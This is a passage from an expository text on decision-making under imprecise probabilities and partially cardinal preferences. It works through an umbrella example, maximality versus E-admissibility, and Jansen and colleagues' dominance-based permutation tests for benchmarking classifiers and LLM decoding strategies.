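Suppose the forecast gets worse, and the fourth walker's chance of staying dry falls from 0.6 to 0.4. Leaving the umbrella at home ($X$) now has expected utility 0.4. Taking it ($Y$) still has expected utility $t$, the utility of a comfortable walk. She judges the step from comfortable to very comfortable greater than the step from miserable to comfortable, so $t$ is below 0.5. If $t$ is 0.3, she should leave the umbrella, and if $t$ is 0.45, she should take it. So neither act dominates the other, but she still has to choose. Any rule for choosing between them must add something to the judgements she has given.

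### Ignoring very small differences

Jansen and colleagues propose adding a threshold δ. With utilities scaled from 0 to 1, we keep only the admissible functions on which two outcomes differ in utility by at least δ whenever she prefers one to the other, and two improvements differ in size by at least δ whenever she judges one greater. In the linear programme for dominance, we fix the margin $\varepsilon$ at δ instead of zero.

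The walker's judgements then require $t\geq\delta$ and $(1-t)-t\geq\delta$, so

$$\delta\leq t\leq\frac{1-\delta}{2}.$$

If δ is 0.2, $t$ lies between 0.2 and 0.4. The expected utility of $X$ is at least as high as every value in that range, so $X$ dominates. If δ is 1/3, $t$ can only be 1/3. If δ is above 1/3, no function is left, because 1/3 is the largest margin her judgements allow.

The method also works with a credal set. If the forecast only narrows her chance of staying dry to between 0.36 and 0.44, $X$ has to win even at 0.36. This requires $(1-\delta)/2\leq 0.36$, so δ must be at least 0.28.

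Raising δ can only remove utility functions, so the set of undominated acts can only shrink, as Jansen and colleagues (2022) prove. They illustrate this with invented data on six algorithms. Three are undominated at δ = 0, two at half the largest consistent δ, and one at the largest. Better information about probabilities works in the same direction. A lemma in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) shows that if one act is at least as good as another for every probability in a credal set, it remains so when we narrow the set.

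### Intervals of expected utility

We can instead give each act an interval, from its lowest to its highest expected utility over all the remaining utility functions and probabilities. At δ = 0, with a known 0.4 chance of staying dry, the interval for $X$ is the single point 0.4, and the interval for $Y$ runs from 0 to 0.5. A cautious rule picks $X$, which has the highest lower end, while an optimistic rule picks $Y$, which has the highest upper end. A mixed rule weights the lower end by α and the upper end by 1 − α. $X$ then scores 0.4 and $Y$ scores 0.5(1 − α), so the walker leaves her umbrella if α is above 0.2 and takes it if α is below.

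These rules never rank an act above one that dominates it, because both ends of the dominating act's interval are at least as high. They can also agree with one another. For the woman with three job offers, the intervals are:

| job | δ = 0 | δ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| first | 0.25 to 1 | 0.415 to 1 |
| second | 0 to 1 | 0.32 to 0.7 |
| third | 0 to 1 | 0.22 to 0.7 |

At δ = 0.03 the first job wins on all three rules.

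Unlike dominance, the intervals depend on the unit and zero chosen for each utility function. Jansen and colleagues scale every function so that the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. If we instead give the miserable walk utility −1 and the comfortable walk 0, the very comfortable walk has utility $(1-t)/t$, which is at least 1. The expected utility of $Y$ is then always 0, while that of $X$ is $0.4(1-t)/t-0.6$, which can be as low as −0.2 and has no upper limit. The cautious rule now picks $Y$ and the optimistic rule picks $X$, reversing their earlier choices. Her judgements are the same under both scalings and don't favour either. Anyone who uses the intervals must therefore defend the claim that the distance from worst to best counts equally on every function.

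### Keeping any act that could be best

Admissibility rules avoid this problem because they compare acts only under one utility function at a time. The simplest rule keeps an act if it is at least as good as every rival under some admissible function. This adds nothing to the walker's judgements and allows her either to take her umbrella or to leave it.

When the probabilities are uncertain too, there are four versions. An act may have to be best for

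- some utility function with some probability distribution;
- some utility function with every distribution;
- some distribution with every utility function;
- every utility function with every distribution.

The last condition is equivalent to dominating every rival. Jansen and colleagues write that the acts that meet it are the same as those that no rival strictly dominates, but this is false in their own example, where all three jobs are undominated and none meets the condition.

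All three jobs pass the first version, but only the first job passes the second. Neither of the others can be best for every distribution, because the first job is best if the first scenario is certain. Jansen and colleagues recommend the first job for this reason. The recommendation seems weak, because the rule requires the job to be best for every distribution but lets us pick whichever admissible utility function favors it. As we saw, other admissible functions can make the first job the worst of the three.

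When the judgements determine a single cardinal utility, the first and third versions both become E-admissibility, a rule from the philosopher Isaac Levi. It keeps an act if at least one distribution in the credal set gives that act the highest expected utility.

### One rival at a time

E-admissibility compares an act with all its rivals at once. We could also compare it with each rival separately, and reject it only if a single rival has higher expected utility for every distribution. Peter Walley's rule, maximality, does this. An example from Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, shows how the two rules differ. A coin lands heads with a probability between 0.28 and 0.7, and six options pay the following amounts of utility:

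| option | heads | tails | expected utility | passes maximality | passes E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | yes | yes |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | no | no |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | yes | no |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | no | no |

Option 5 is the cautious choice, since it has the highest lower end. It is at least as good as option 3 if the probability of heads is at most 0.35, and at least as good as option 2 if that probability is at least 0.4125. No probability satisfies both conditions, so option 5 is never best, even though no single alternative is always better.

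Troffaes gives a reason to reject option 5. Choosing option 2 with probability 0.2 and option 3 with probability 0.8 gives an expected 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails, while option 5 gives only 2.35 either way. Klaus's mixed restaurant had the same weakness. The argument is decisive if the person can randomise. If she can't, that mixture isn't available, and she might still reasonably want an option whose value doesn't depend on the coin.

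Jansen (2018), in *Some Contributions to Decision Making in Complex Information Settings*, describes a compromise in which an act may use different distributions against different rivals, provided they differ by no more than a chosen limit. Option 5 needs two probabilities of heads at least 0.0625 apart, so it passes if the limit is at least that large. The thesis also describes ways to measure how wide a range of distributions an act is best over. The width is about 0.27 for option 3, 0.12 for option 2 and only 0.03 for option 1, which helps show how fragile the case for option 1 is. But it would be a mistake to choose option 3 just because its range is widest, since the credal set doesn't make a wide range more probable than a narrow one.

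As the credal set narrows, E-admissibility and maximality can rule out more options but cannot add any. The cautious rule, however, can switch from one option to another. If we learn that the probability of heads is at least 0.4, the lowest expected utility of option 3 rises to 2.4, and the rule selects option 3 instead of option 5.

### "For every" and "there is"

Pairwise comparison becomes more complicated when the utilities are also uncertain. Jansen and colleagues define six relations between acts. These differ in whether one act must be at least as good as the other for every utility function or only for some, whether this must hold for every distribution or only for some, and whether the utility function or the distribution is chosen first.

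To see how the order can matter, suppose the walker has only ranked her three outcomes and must choose between an east trail and a west trail. A sheltered trail is comfortable in any weather. An exposed trail is very comfortable if it stays dry and miserable if it rains. One forecaster says that the east trail will be sheltered and the west exposed, with a 0.4 chance of staying dry. Another says that the west trail will be sheltered and the east exposed, with a 0.6 chance of staying dry. The advantage of the east trail in expected utility is then $t-0.4$ on the first forecast and $0.6-t$ on the second:

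| | $t=0.2$ | $t=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| first forecast | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| second forecast | 0.4 | −0.2 |

For every utility function, some forecast favours the east trail, but no single forecast favours it for all utility functions. Requiring a single forecast would be a stronger condition, because a forecast that worked for all the functions would work for each one.

The difference disappears if she also considers mixtures of the two forecasts. If each gets a weight of one half, the east trail's advantage is 0.1 whatever $t$ is. This is an instance of von Neumann's minimax theorem. Credal sets normally contain all mixtures of their members, and so does the set of admissible utilities. Swapping the order then makes no difference, except in some borderline cases where the two acts tie. In practice, the important choice is whether "every" applies to the utilities, the probabilities or both.

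Only the relation that requires "every" for both is always transitive. If $X$ is at least as good as $Y$ on each combination, and $Y$ is at least as good as $Z$, then $X$ is at least as good as $Z$. With "some" for both, transitivity can fail. Suppose the first walk is still available, and so is a wetter one where the chance of staying dry without an umbrella is only 0.3. The wetter walk without an umbrella is at least as good as taking the umbrella if $t$ is 0.2, and taking the umbrella is at least as good as $X$ if $t$ is 0.45. But the wetter walk is never as good as $X$, because 0.3 is less than 0.4.

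Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, describe the same conflict for a person with one utility function and many probabilities. Under Truman Bewley's rule, she prefers an act only if it is better on every probability. This rule is transitive but leaves some pairs of acts unranked. Ehud Lehrer and Roee Teper's rule, under which being better on at least one probability is enough, ranks every pair but is not transitive. Nakamura and Yanagita also study a person who has several sets of probabilities, as if she were consulting several experts who are each unsure. She might prefer an act if some expert finds it better on all of that expert's probabilities, or if every expert finds it better on at least one. These tests can disagree. She can accept a preference that passes either test if she wants to compare every pair of acts, or require both if she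 wants to make sure that a third act never reverses her ranking of two sure things.

When the judgements on outcomes leave only one cardinal utility, those of the six relations that require "every" distribution become Bewley's dominance. Those that require only "some" distribution become maximality, if we reject an act whenever a rival is at least as good as it but it is not at least as good as the rival.

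### A best act that maximin rejects

Jansen and colleagues use four outcomes to show what can go wrong if we ignore partial information. The person ranks the outcomes completely, and state 1 has a probability of at most 0.5:

| | state 1 | state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| act $F$ | worst outcome | best outcome |
| act $G$ | second-best outcome | third-best outcome |

Her one judgement about strength of preference is that going from the third-best outcome to the best is a greater improvement than going from the worst to the second-best. The first improvement is $F$'s advantage over $G$ in state 2, and the second is $G$'s advantage over $F$ in state 1. Since $F$'s advantage is greater and state 2 is at least as probable as state 1, $F$ has the higher expected utility for every admissible function and every distribution in the credal set.

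Abraham Wald's maximin rule compares acts only by their worst outcomes. $F$'s worst outcome is the worst overall and $G$'s is the third-best overall, so the rule selects $G$, even though $G$ is not best for any compatible combination. Maximin uses neither the limit on the probability of state 1 nor the comparison of improvements. The cautious rule for intervals uses both and selects $F$. At δ = 0, the interval for $F$ runs from 0.5 to 1, and the interval for $G$ runs from 0 to 0.5.

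This is a good argument against using maximin when we know more than a ranking, but, as with dominance, it works only for someone who already accepts expected utility. If the second-best and third-best outcomes have values 0.5 and 0.25 on Beth's scale $v$, and the states are equally likely, the expectation of $\sqrt{v}$ is 0.5 for $F$ and about 0.6 for $G$, so she picks $G$ without ignoring any information.

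### Choosing δ and α

The person's judgements don't supply the two remaining parameters. Jansen and colleagues compare δ to the just noticeable difference in psychology, the smallest difference a person can detect. They argue that if she notices that she prefers one outcome to another, the two must differ by at least this much. This explains what δ means but doesn't give its value, which they admit is hard to measure when preferences are incomplete. The comparison also doesn't explain why the same threshold should apply to outcomes and to differences between improvements, which seem harder to judge. Because δ is a fraction of the distance from the worst outcome to the best, the difference it represents depends on which outcomes are listed. If we added a broken leg to the walker's outcomes, the other three might all lie in the top tenth of the scale, and a δ of 0.2 would exclude her real utilities.

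A large δ can even reverse the advice. If the walker had only ranked the three outcomes, setting δ to 0.4 would put $t$ between 0.4 and 0.6, so $Y$ would dominate and she should take the umbrella. With her comparison of the two steps and a δ of 0.2, $X$ dominates. Setting a threshold assumes that each of her strict judgements reflects a difference of at least δ. The first recommendation therefore assumes that a comfortable walk is at least 0.4 better than a miserable one, and it is wrong if $t$ is really 0.3.

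As a safeguard, Jansen and colleagues suggest that the adviser raise δ until the chosen rule first separates the acts, then ask the person whether she accepts ignoring differences below that value. If she doesn't, the choice stays open. This is a sensible use of δ, since the person judges a value that would otherwise be arbitrary. But the adviser can ask a more precise question. For the walker, $X$ is the better choice exactly when $t$ is at most 0.4, meaning that the step from miserable to comfortable is at most two thirds as large as the step from comfortable to very comfortable. She may find that comparison easier to judge than a threshold for all her judgements.

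Such questions may not take much extra effort. *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (2026) cites a finding by Haidinger and colleagues that asking how strong a preference is takes only slightly more effort than asking for the preference itself. In one method, people sort options into levels and put blank cards between the levels to show how far apart they are.

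The weight α is harder to defend. Jansen and colleagues introduce it simply as a fixed parameter that reflects the person's attitude to ambiguity. An adviser can at least calculate the value of α at which the choice changes, which is 0.2 in the walker's case, and then needs to know only whether the walker's α is above or below it. It is easy to understand why she would be cautious about an unknown chance of rain, since she can't find out the chance by thinking about it, but caution about her own utilities is stranger. If the interval for $Y$ is wide only because the adviser hasn't asked enough, the adviser can ask more. If she has thought about it and still can't say how good a comfortable walk is, there may be no true value of $t$ to be cautious about. She can then take the umbrella or leave it without going against any judgement she has made.

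## Comparing machine-learning models by dominance

Choosing a machine-learning model is also a choice under uncertainty, because nobody knows in advance what data the model will have to handle. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as spam and not spam. Researchers run classifiers on many data sets and record several measures, such as accuracy and speed. One classifier may be more accurate and another faster, and their order may change from one data set to the next. In 2023 Jansen and colleagues applied generalised stochastic dominance to this problem.

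### Scores as outcomes, data sets as states

Each classifier is an act and each data set is a state. The outcome is the list of scores the classifier gets on that data set. If the data sets are equally likely, a classifier's expected utility is the average utility of its score lists. One classifier then dominates another if its average is at least as high as the other's for every admissible utility function.

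The judgements also come from the scores. For $R_1$, one list is at least as good as another if its score is at least as high on every measure. For $R_2$, we must first say which measures are cardinal. If accuracy (the share of cases a classifier gets right) is cardinal, a rise from 0.80 to 0.90 is a greater improvement than a rise from 0.80 to 0.85. A rating of "low", "medium" or "high" for ease of interpretation is only ordinal. In the 2023 definition, one exchange is at least as great an improvement as another if it gains at least as much on every cardinal measure.

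This definition fails when some measures are ordinal. Suppose two classifiers are equally accurate, but one is easier to interpret. $R_1$ ranks that one higher, but $R_2$ depends only on accuracy, so it ranks exchanging one for the other as equal to no change. No utility function can satisfy both. The error did not affect the 2023 results, because no analysis mixed ordinal and cardinal measures. The main analyses treated every measure as cardinal, and one treated every measure as ordinal and did not compare improvements. *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2024) uses a better definition, which also requires the greater exchange to start at least as low and end at least as high on every ordinal measure. The woman with three job offers compared benefits in the same way.

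Treating accuracy as cardinal is a judgement about strength of preference. It means that going from 0.98 to 0.99 counts as the same improvement as going from 0.60 to 0.61, even though the first removes half of a classifier's errors and the second removes one in forty. Someone who disagrees can rescale accuracy before applying the method or treat it as ordinal.

If every measure is cardinal and the utility functions cover every possible list of scores, equal gains must add equal utility wherever they start, so every admissible function is a weighted sum of the scores with positive weights. One classifier therefore dominates another exactly when its average score is at least as high on every measure. In practice, the linear programme includes only the lists that occur in the data, plus a best and a worst one. This admits more functions, so dominance ranks fewer pairs of classifiers.

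### Why average ranks can reverse

A common alternative, which Demšar proposed in 2006, is to rank the classifiers on each data set and average the ranks. Jansen and colleagues use a small example to show what can go wrong:

| classifier | data sets 1, 2 and 3 | data sets 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| first | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| second | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| third | 0.9 | 0.7 |

With only the first two classifiers, we give two points to the better one on each data set and one point to the other. The first gets 8 points and the second gets 7. If we add the third classifier and give three points for first place, two for second and one for third, the first still has 8 points but the second now has 9, even though their scores on the data sets have not changed. The third classifier comes between them on data sets 4 and 5, so the second now beats the first by two points on each of those instead of one.

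A ranking by dominance cannot reverse in this way. The first classifier scores 0.8 on three of the five data sets and the second does so on only two, so the first has a higher average utility under every utility function that rises with the score.

Adding a third classifier can settle an unresolved comparison between two others, if the linear programme includes its scores. Suppose one classifier scores 0.6 on all three data sets, and another scores 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75. With 0 and 1 as the worst and best scores, the differences between scores fix the utility of 0.5 at 0.5 and of 0.75 at 0.75, but 0.6 can have any utility between 0.5 and 0.625. The second classifier's average utility is about 0.583, so neither dominates. Now add a third classifier with scores of 0.55, 0.65 and 0.7. The scores from 0.5 to 0.75 then form a standard sequence, so the utility of 0.6 must be 0.6 and the first classifier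 dominates the second. Jansen and colleagues' claim that other classifiers make no difference to a comparison is therefore true only if the set of score lists stays the same when we add them.

### The permutation test

A benchmark contains only a sample of the data sets a classifier might face, so dominance in the benchmark may be due to chance. Jansen and colleagues test for this by shuffling the results:

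1. Run both classifiers on the same $s$ data sets and record $s$ score lists for each.
2. Solve the linear programme to find the first classifier's smallest advantage in average utility over all admissible functions.
3. Pool the $2s$ lists and split them into two groups of $s$, as if each group had come from one classifier.
4. Find the smallest advantage for this split, and repeat for every possible split or a large random selection.
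5. Reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level if the real advantage is greater than at least 95% of the shuffled ones.

With 16 data sets there are about 601 million splits, so the researchers drew 1,000 at random. They also describe the test as randomly swapping the two classifiers' results on each data set, but that is a different procedure, because pooling can give one classifier both results from the same data set. If some data sets are much harder than others, pooling makes the shuffled values vary more, so the test is more likely to miss a real difference.

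The null hypothesis is that the second classifier dominates the first. This includes the case where both have the same distribution of scores, which the shuffling simulates. Because the null hypothesis doesn't include the case where neither dominates, a significant result is evidence that the second classifier does not dominate the first, but it doesn't prove that the first dominates the second. Jansen and colleagues would have preferred to test the hypothesis that the first does not dominate the second, but found the distribution of the smallest advantage too difficult to analyse under that hypothesis.

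A positive threshold δ also lets the test distinguish narrow dominance from dominance by a wide margin. At δ = 0, the programme often allows a function that gives all the observed lists the same utility. The smallest advantage is then zero whenever the first classifier dominates, whatever the margin. Even a tiny positive δ excludes that function.

### Results from 2023

The first experiment compared seven artificial classifiers on two cardinal measures. Each classifier had a fixed expected score on each measure, to which the computer added random noise. In ten of the 21 pairs, one classifier was better on both measures, and in the other 11, each was better on one measure. The researchers combined three sizes of gap between classifiers (0.01, 0.05 and 0.1) with four numbers of data sets (7, 10, 15 and 18), and ran each of the twelve scenarios 25 times.

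The dominance test was compared with two extensions of Demšar's test. The strict extension requires a classifier to be significantly better on every measure. The lenient one requires it to be significantly better on at least one measure and not significantly worse on any, but it produces too many false positives. Without significance testing, dominance and average ranks recovered the true order about equally well. With testing, dominance did at least as well as the strict extension in all twelve scenarios. It also beat the lenient extension when the gap was at least 0.05 and there were at least 15 data sets. A δ of 0.00001 did at least as well as a δ of zero throughout.

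The second experiment compared eight standard algorithms on 16 public data sets, each with two categories. It used accuracy, the area under the curve (the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one), and the Brier score, which measures the error in predicted probabilities. The main analysis treated all three measures as cardinal. At δ = 0, gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, dominated the other seven algorithms in the sample. Random forests and boosted stumps came next, and neither dominated the other at any threshold. When all three measures were treated as ordinal, the method became ordinary stochastic dominance and ordered only two pairs. Gradient boosting and boosted stumps each dominated CART, which builds a single decision tree. Even at δ = 0.06, about eight times the largest threshold possible in the cardinal analysis,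 no algorithm came out best.

The significance tests supported less of this order. Eight algorithms give 56 comparisons, counting each direction separately. A Bonferroni correction guards against chance findings by dividing the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons.

| test | significant on its own | significant after Bonferroni correction |
|---|---|---|
| dominance, δ = 0 | 1 | 0 |
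| dominance, δ = 0.00001 | 15 | 4 |
| strict rank-based test | 3 | 3 |

The two thresholds gave the same order in the sample, so the additional findings came from the test's greater power. Jansen and colleagues count 11 of the 15 comparisons as significant for the order as a whole, including four in which gradient boosting beats an algorithm other than CART. But only four comparisons, all with CART, survive the Bonferroni correction, which requires the real advantage to exceed more than 99.91% of the shuffled ones. By this stricter standard, the dominance test found only one more difference than the rank-based test.

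### Models that no rival dominates

The group's next work, also from 2023, extended the test to any data whose scale of measurement varies from one part of the data to another. Jansen's habilitation of January 2025 describes preference systems as scales that can lie anywhere between ordinal and cardinal. Poverty data are an example, because income is cardinal but education may be only ordinal. The habilitation also treats δ as a guard against noise, since it removes extreme utility functions that fit only the sample at hand.

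The same work made the test more robust. Suppose up to $k$ of the $s$ data sets came from some unrelated source, and nobody knows which ones. In the worst case, this pushes the real value and the shuffled values towards each other. A shuffled value then counts as evidence against the null hypothesis only if it differs from the real one, in the right direction, by more than

$$\frac{2k}{s-k}.$$

In 2024 Jansen and colleagues tested whether any rival dominates a given classifier, a question that suits the null hypothesis better. For each rival, the null is that it dominates the classifier. They compute the rival's smallest advantage over the classifier and reject the null if this is unusually low, meaning that some admissible function strongly favours the classifier. If they can reject the null for every rival, they conclude that the classifier belongs to the set of undominated models, which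 they call the GSD-front.

This set is never larger than the Pareto front, which excludes a classifier only if a single rival beats it on every data set. Suppose one classifier has accuracies of 0.75, 0.85, 0.91 and 0.96 on four data sets, and another has 0.99, 0.91, 0.85 and 0.75. Both are slow on the first and last data sets and fast on the other two. Each is more accurate on two data sets, so both are on the Pareto front. But if we reverse the order of the second classifier's results, they match the first's in speed and accuracy, except that the last accuracy is 0.99 instead of 0.96. The second classifier therefore dominates the first when the data sets are equally likely.

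The researchers applied the method to seven classifiers on 80 data sets from OpenML, a public platform. They treated accuracy as cardinal, but sorted training time and running time into ten ordinal categories each because both depend on the computer. All seven classifiers were on the Pareto front, but only random forests, CART and a nearest-neighbour method were undominated under the method. CART dominated the support vector machine, a more elaborate method. On 36 data sets, CART was at least as good on all three measures and better on one or more. The support vector machine was more accurate on another 41, but slower to train or run. OpenML's users choose their own settings, so these results may not show each algorithm's best performance.

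The support vector machine passed the test against four of the six other models, and would still have passed even if about seven of the 80 data sets had been unreliable. In a second study, on 62 data sets, the test did not show that a newly proposed classifier was undominated by any of five established ones.

Jansen's habilitation also describes a companion method that ranks the classifiers on each data set as far as the measures agree, then calculates how typical each of these partial rankings is. The method doesn't produce an overall order, but it can show whether such an order reflects most data sets or only a few. It has no significance test.

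### Applications to language models

*Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to decoding strategies, the rules a language model uses to pick each next word from the probabilities it has calculated. For each of 50 prompts from Wikipedia and Wikinews, the researchers compared a human continuation with five from Qwen 2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, each produced with a different strategy. An automatic score served as the cardinal measure. Two of the researchers rated each text from 1 to 5 without knowing its source, and these ratings served as two ordinal measures.

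All five tests were significant, so none of the strategies dominated human writing. This is a weak result, because human writing only has to come out ahead under one admissible function. It is also fragile, since it can tolerate at most one unreliable prompt. The method does not have to weigh the automatic score against the ratings, but the score itself combines predictability, variety and coherence by a fixed formula. Anyone who weighs those three differently would need to enter them separately.

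Other researchers still prefer a single ranking. In *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) estimate an average ranking score for each language model from people's preferences between answers, including ties, and measure the uncertainty in these scores. Such scores suit a leaderboard, which needs a complete order. Dominance is more useful when the measures conflict and nobody can justify particular weights for them.

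### Comparable scores and representative data

The one real advantage of average ranks is that they don't require a score of 0.8 to mean the same thing on every data set. Dominance does require this, because it applies one utility function to all the data sets. In the 2023 study, the eight algorithms had accuracies between 0.761 and 0.789 on data about blood donors, and between 0.965 and 0.995 on data about banknotes. Dominance treats the worst result on banknotes as far better than the best result on blood donors, although 0.965 may be poor for an easy task and 0.789 good for a hard one.

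Jansen and colleagues reply that researchers can make scores comparable if they specify the task in enough detail. They also prove that dominance doesn't change if random differences in difficulty shift or stretch all the classifiers' scores alike, provided these differences are independent of everything else about the data sets. But difficulty is usually a feature of the data set and may affect some classifiers more than others. Researchers could instead rescale each data set's scores before comparing them, or give each data set its own preference system. Either way, someone must judge how improvements on different tasks compare, because this can't be determined from the scores alone.

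The significance tests also assume that the data sets are independent random draws from some population. The 16 public data sets were not random draws, since the researchers chose ones that needed little preparation. No one has a list of all classification problems to draw from. The robust test allows for a few bad data sets, but it can't correct a benchmark that leaves out a whole kind of problem.

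The amount of computation also limits the method. The number of constraints can grow with the fourth power of the number of different score lists. Two classifiers on 16 data sets produce up to 34 lists, including the best and worst, which gives up to $34^4$, or about 1.3 million, constraints. With 80 data sets, the figure is about 690 million. These are upper limits, because $R_2$ compares only exchanges that $R_1$ ranks. The shuffling requires 56,000 linear programmes, one for each of the 1,000 splits in each of 56 comparisons. The constraints for a given pair stay the same across splits, so the software needs to build them only once per pair. If every measure is cardinal and we accept functions that cover all possible scores, comparing the averages is enough and no linear programme is needed.
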